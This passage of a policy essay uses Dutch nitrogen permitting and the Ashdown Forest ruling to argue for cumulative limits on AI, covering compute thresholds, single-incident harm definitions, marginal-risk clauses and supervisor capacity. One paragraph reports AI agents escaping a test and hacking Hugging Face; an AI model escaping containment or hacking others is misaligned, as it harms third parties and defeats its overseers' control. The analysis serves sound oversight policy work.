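
The software maintainers are a useful test of the nitrogen rules because their load does add up. The table starts before any of the three new models arrived, when the maintainers could handle 500 reports and received 450.

| Rule in the Dutch cases | What it would mean for the maintainers |
|---|---|
| The background load counts | There is room for 50 more reports, whoever caused the first 450 |
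| One assessment may cover many projects | A single study of the repair queue could support several approvals, if it were as rigorous as a study of one model |
| Uncertain future benefits do not count | A plan to double capacity with automatic repairs creates no room until the repairs demonstrably work |
| Exemptions need proof | Models that add very few reports are exempt only if all of them together fit into the room |
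| Netting belongs in the full assessment | A developer cannot subtract a retiring model's reports at screening |
| An exceeded limit leaves less room | At 505 reports, new models would normally have to wait until the load falls |

A regulator would be most likely to repeat the mistake of the Dutch nitrogen programme when granting exemptions. Twenty models that each add four reports a month would together add 80, which is more than the room available, even though each model's addition looks negligible on its own.

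A joint assessment would be most useful for shared components. If thirty companies use the same filter on the same cloud, one study of the filter should be enough. But as with the nitrogen programme, an error in the joint assessment would undermine every approval that depends on it. If the filter also failed for all the companies at once, they would lose their protection and the legal basis for their products at the same time.

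Netting would come up often, because developers replace their models every few months. Suppose an old model accounts for 40 of the 450 reports and its successor would account for 55. At screening, the regulator would add the 55 to the existing load, get 505 and order a full assessment. In that assessment, the developer could show that the old model will be switched off, which would bring the total down to 465.

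A developer would need good evidence to get credit for retiring an old model. If the model's users move to a competitor instead of the successor, their reports keep arriving. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run, and should get no credit.

The additionality requirement is harder to carry over, because it depends on the state's duty under Article 6(2) to stop the heath from deteriorating. No comparable law obliges a government to keep the load on software maintainers within their capacity, so a regulator could refuse new models while nobody had to reduce the load from old ones. Developers would then be stuck like the goat farmer in Leersum, but with less hope that a court would order the government to act. A legislature that wanted cumulative limits would have to create the duty along with the permit rule.

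### Two plans for Ashdown Forest

An English case shows how a per-project threshold can fail even when everyone applies it correctly. Cars on the A26 add nitrogen to Ashdown Forest, a protected heath in East Sussex. Officials treated an increase of fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day as too small to need further study, because that corresponded to less than about 1% of the heath's critical load for nitrogen.

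Wealden District Council's plan for new housing would add 950 vehicles a day, and a plan for neighbouring Lewes and part of the South Downs National Park would add 190. Each was below the threshold, and Natural England, the government's nature adviser, had accepted that nobody needed to add them together. Wealden challenged the Lewes plan in the High Court. In March 2017 the judge held that the two figures should have been combined, which put the total over the threshold at 1,140, and quashed part of the Lewes plan.

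Most AI rules are still applied to one model at a time, just as that traffic threshold was applied to one plan at a time. Raman and colleagues noticed this gap in their own work. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable risk only by what malicious users could do with a model. After workshops and new drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, they concluded that the most likely insidious harms would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields, and they widened the definition to include cascading and simultaneous failures.

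### Thresholds that count training

California's S.B. 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

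On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Under S.B. 53, a catastrophic risk must come from a "frontier model", so a catastrophe caused by one of those smaller models would fall outside the definition regardless of the death toll.

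backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post published the next day, called this bad news for proposals to police AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need only clusters that nobody monitors. A reply pointed out that the statement covers "most" models, and that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. That is a fair correction, but it does not rescue the threshold for long if developers keep getting more ability out of the same computation.

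A more basic problem for cumulative effects is that the threshold counts the computation used to train a model and ignores how much the model is used. A model that serves a hundred million people can have the same training figure as one that nobody uses.

Forty models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each would all be exempt in California, although together they would have used twenty times the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover those models but would still not measure their combined load.

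Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss is a closer measure of ability than a count of operations. But, as Kaplan notes, it leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. Each developer would also still apply the limits to its own models.

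California must review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting comments for the first review on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department must still consider recent developments, so it could take the new figures into account. Under the law, it should also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Training computation meets the first two criteria reasonably well. The combined load on a repair queue or a supervisor would meet all three poorly, which helps to explain why lawmakers chose a figure for each model.

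### Harm in one incident

Under S.B. 53, the 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage must arise from "a single incident". If criminals used AI models in 500 separate attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million of damage, the total would be $2.5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. A lawyer could argue that the attacks were one incident if all 500 attackers used the same trick to get past the same filter, but the definition does not settle the point.

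S.B. 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model "materially" contributed. This is fair to a developer whose model played a trivial part. But when ten systems each contribute a little to a harm, none of them may have contributed materially, even though they caused it together.

California's AI safety law has already missed smaller events. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November the state responded to such incidents by recommending stronger rules, which would expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown and allow it to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading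 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes dozens of these incidents. Better reporting would at least make it possible to count the small incidents and look for a common cause.

Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois among those with frontier AI laws. One Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, copies the single-incident wording and the 10^26 figure, but it would also make developers report a loss of control that injured nobody if the event showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Such a rule might have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

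### When other people's risk becomes an excuse

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Anthropic's reason was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. These are known as marginal-risk clauses, because the test is how much a model adds to an existing risk.

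The nitrogen rulings make a new barn harder to approve when other people's emissions have already overloaded a heath, whereas a marginal-risk clause makes a new AI model easier to justify when other people's models are already dangerous.

The difference grows with every release. Suppose each new model is allowed to increase the risk by 10% over what is already on the market. After ten such increases, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its original level, without any developer breaking the rule. With a fixed baseline, the first release would have used up the whole 10%.

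Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with an appropriate "base case" to decide whether it adds minimal or substantial risk. This would prevent the ratchet only if the base case were fixed at a particular date, as the Dutch programme started from 2014 deposition levels.

Developers can defend these clauses with the argument the five competitors used earlier, that withholding one model achieves little if the others are released. Only a regulator with authority over all the developers can answer this argument, by assessing whether the models' combined risk is acceptable.

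### Who gets the remaining room

Once a limit exists, somebody has to decide who may use what is left. In the Ashdown Forest case, Wealden's plan used 950 of the 1,000 vehicles within the limit. Lewes needed 190, but only 50 remained. Wealden got the larger share because its plan came first, and nobody had decided that its houses were more valuable than houses in Lewes.

Although first come, first served is cheap to run and leaves officials little room for favouritism, it would be a poor choice for AI because it would give developers another reason to hurry. A company might apply with a half-tested model just to reserve its place, much as Dutch businesses held permissions for installations they had never built.

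Giving existing users priority protects hospitals and others that already depend on a model. But it also protects old models from competition with safer new ones and rewards a developer for making itself hard to replace, as the conditions in the Doel case might. Rights to add to a shared load should at least expire, unlike the indefinite allotments in the Dutch programme.

An auction would give the room to the highest bidder. The government could spend the proceeds on more software maintainers, but their work should not count as new room until they had been hired and trained. The obvious objection is that a company like Anthropic, which spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, could outbid any hospital or university.

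Auctions also need interchangeable units, such as megawatts on the same power line. A system added to a server that already runs thirty-nine others raises the risk of joint failure more than a system on a separate server does, so selling both the same "unit" of risk would make no sense.

Alternatively, the government could reserve room for uses it considers important, as the Dutch programme did for its priority projects. This would protect hospitals without making them bid, but it would also give ministers the kind of power to favour or disfavour companies that worried critics of the US government's actions in June 2026. The least bad arrangement is probably a mixture, in which the law sets aside a fixed share for public services under published criteria and the authority auctions the rest for a year or two at a time, wherever it can define a unit to sell.

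For services that fail together, the authority should also consider how systems are distributed among providers. If the forty ambulance systems ran on eight unrelated providers, five on each, one provider's failure would affect at most five cities, which is as many as their neighbours could cover. More than five would fail only if two providers had their fault in the same year. Without making any system safer, this would cut the chance of such a failure to about 0.003%, from 0.1% on a single provider. The practical difficulty is finding eight large cloud providers that do not depend on the same chips, software and network companies.

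### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Different bodies would have to run different limits. Grid operators already decide who may connect, and a national cybersecurity agency could monitor repair backlogs. Cloud providers are attractive candidates to run the rest, because they know which customers share their equipment and can cut one off within minutes. They are also few, so a regulator could supervise them more easily than the thousands of companies that build on AI models.

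A compute provider can measure how many chips a customer uses and how much electricity they draw. It usually cannot see what the customer's model is doing, and customers would object if it tried to find out. Neumann and Singh point out that each participant in an AI supply chain normally sees only the components it manages, and that nobody sees the whole.

Providers also have their own interests. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells computing to OpenAI, while Google sells computing to Anthropic and competes with it. If such a company decided which developer got the remaining room, the others would have good reason to distrust the decision. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows how much influence a provider can have, though it isn't evidence of bias, because it went against Amazon's financial interest.

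A provider can also cause the shared fault. If its update can bring down forty systems, the update should have its own assessment, and the provider should not approve it. Otherwise a provider could clear its own update, as Coillte, the Irish forestry company, cleared its own cable beside the mussels. Providers would be better placed to supply records, which a public authority could check and use in its own decisions.

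Larsen and Dean (2026) propose records of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 4% for other research, including safety. Larsen and Dean would then cap the share used for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but they think this would probably not be enough on its own.

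The nitrogen cases suggest a reason for caution about capping the share of compute used for capabilities research. Such a cap doesn't limit the total amount of research, just as a rule requiring cleaner barns doesn't limit the number of cows. If the company's compute quadruples within a year, as Anthropic's spending has been doing, 15% of the new total is 60% of the old one, so the company does almost as much capabilities research as it did before the cap. It still does far less than it would have done without one, which is what Larsen and Dean want.

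In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), comes closer to proposing a limit on the total. Three of his five principles for legislation, on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, concern individual developers or their models. The other two are speed limits on AI that improves itself and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. A limit on the overall pace could give software maintainers and supervisors time to catch up, but it would not show whether they had. Similarly, the Dutch cabinet's new emission targets may reduce the national total without helping a particular heath.

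### Loads that cross borders

Dutch authorities cannot refuse permits to German farmers, but they have to count the nitrogen that drifts across the border, so foreign emissions reduce the room for Dutch projects. The same rule would be awkward for AI. If unregulated foreign models led to 480 of the 500 reports the maintainers can handle, developers who obeyed the law would have to share the remaining 20.

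Whether a developer can escape a limit by moving its work abroad depends on what the limit protects. Moving a model from a data centre in Dublin to one in Norway reduces the load on Dublin's grid, which may be what the Irish authorities want. But software maintainers would get the same reports as before. Limits that protect habitats and grids can therefore be local, whereas limits on maintainers' repair queues or on attacks would need agreements between countries, or rules that depend on where a model is used.

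Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He argues that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Export controls can slow the growth of computing abroad, but they are less effective if capable models need fewer chips each year. No country can inspect every small cluster where someone might run a published model.

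### Measuring a critical load for AI

The largest gap is scientific. Ecologists set critical loads after decades of fieldwork, in which they added nitrogen to experimental plots and watched grass replace heather. Nobody has comparable figures for how many agents a hospital can supervise or how many AI systems can safely share one provider. Without such figures, a regulator applying the no-adverse-effect test would have to refuse almost everything, since any addition might exceed the safe limit.

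Some of the figures could come from fairly simple experiments. A company could slip ten known errors into each day's requests from its AI agents and gradually increase the number of requests. If its supervisors caught nine or ten errors at 60 requests a day and only five at 90, their limit would lie in between. Software maintainers could record how long repairs take as the number of reports rises. Cloud companies could switch off a shared component in a drill and see which services stop.

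The results would differ between workplaces, as critical loads differ between bogs and dunes. They would also go out of date much faster, because better tools can raise a supervisor's capacity and better agents can make their errors harder to spot. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety when data are scarce. If supervisors began to miss errors at 70 requests a day, a hospital might set its limit at 50.

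This would be prudent but would not meet the standard in the Dutch rulings, because a margin chosen by judgment does not remove reasonable scientific doubt. A legislature could still adopt such a limit openly, as a choice about acceptable risk. It should then require the authority to measure again at fixed intervals and to stop approving additions if the measurements show the limit was too high.
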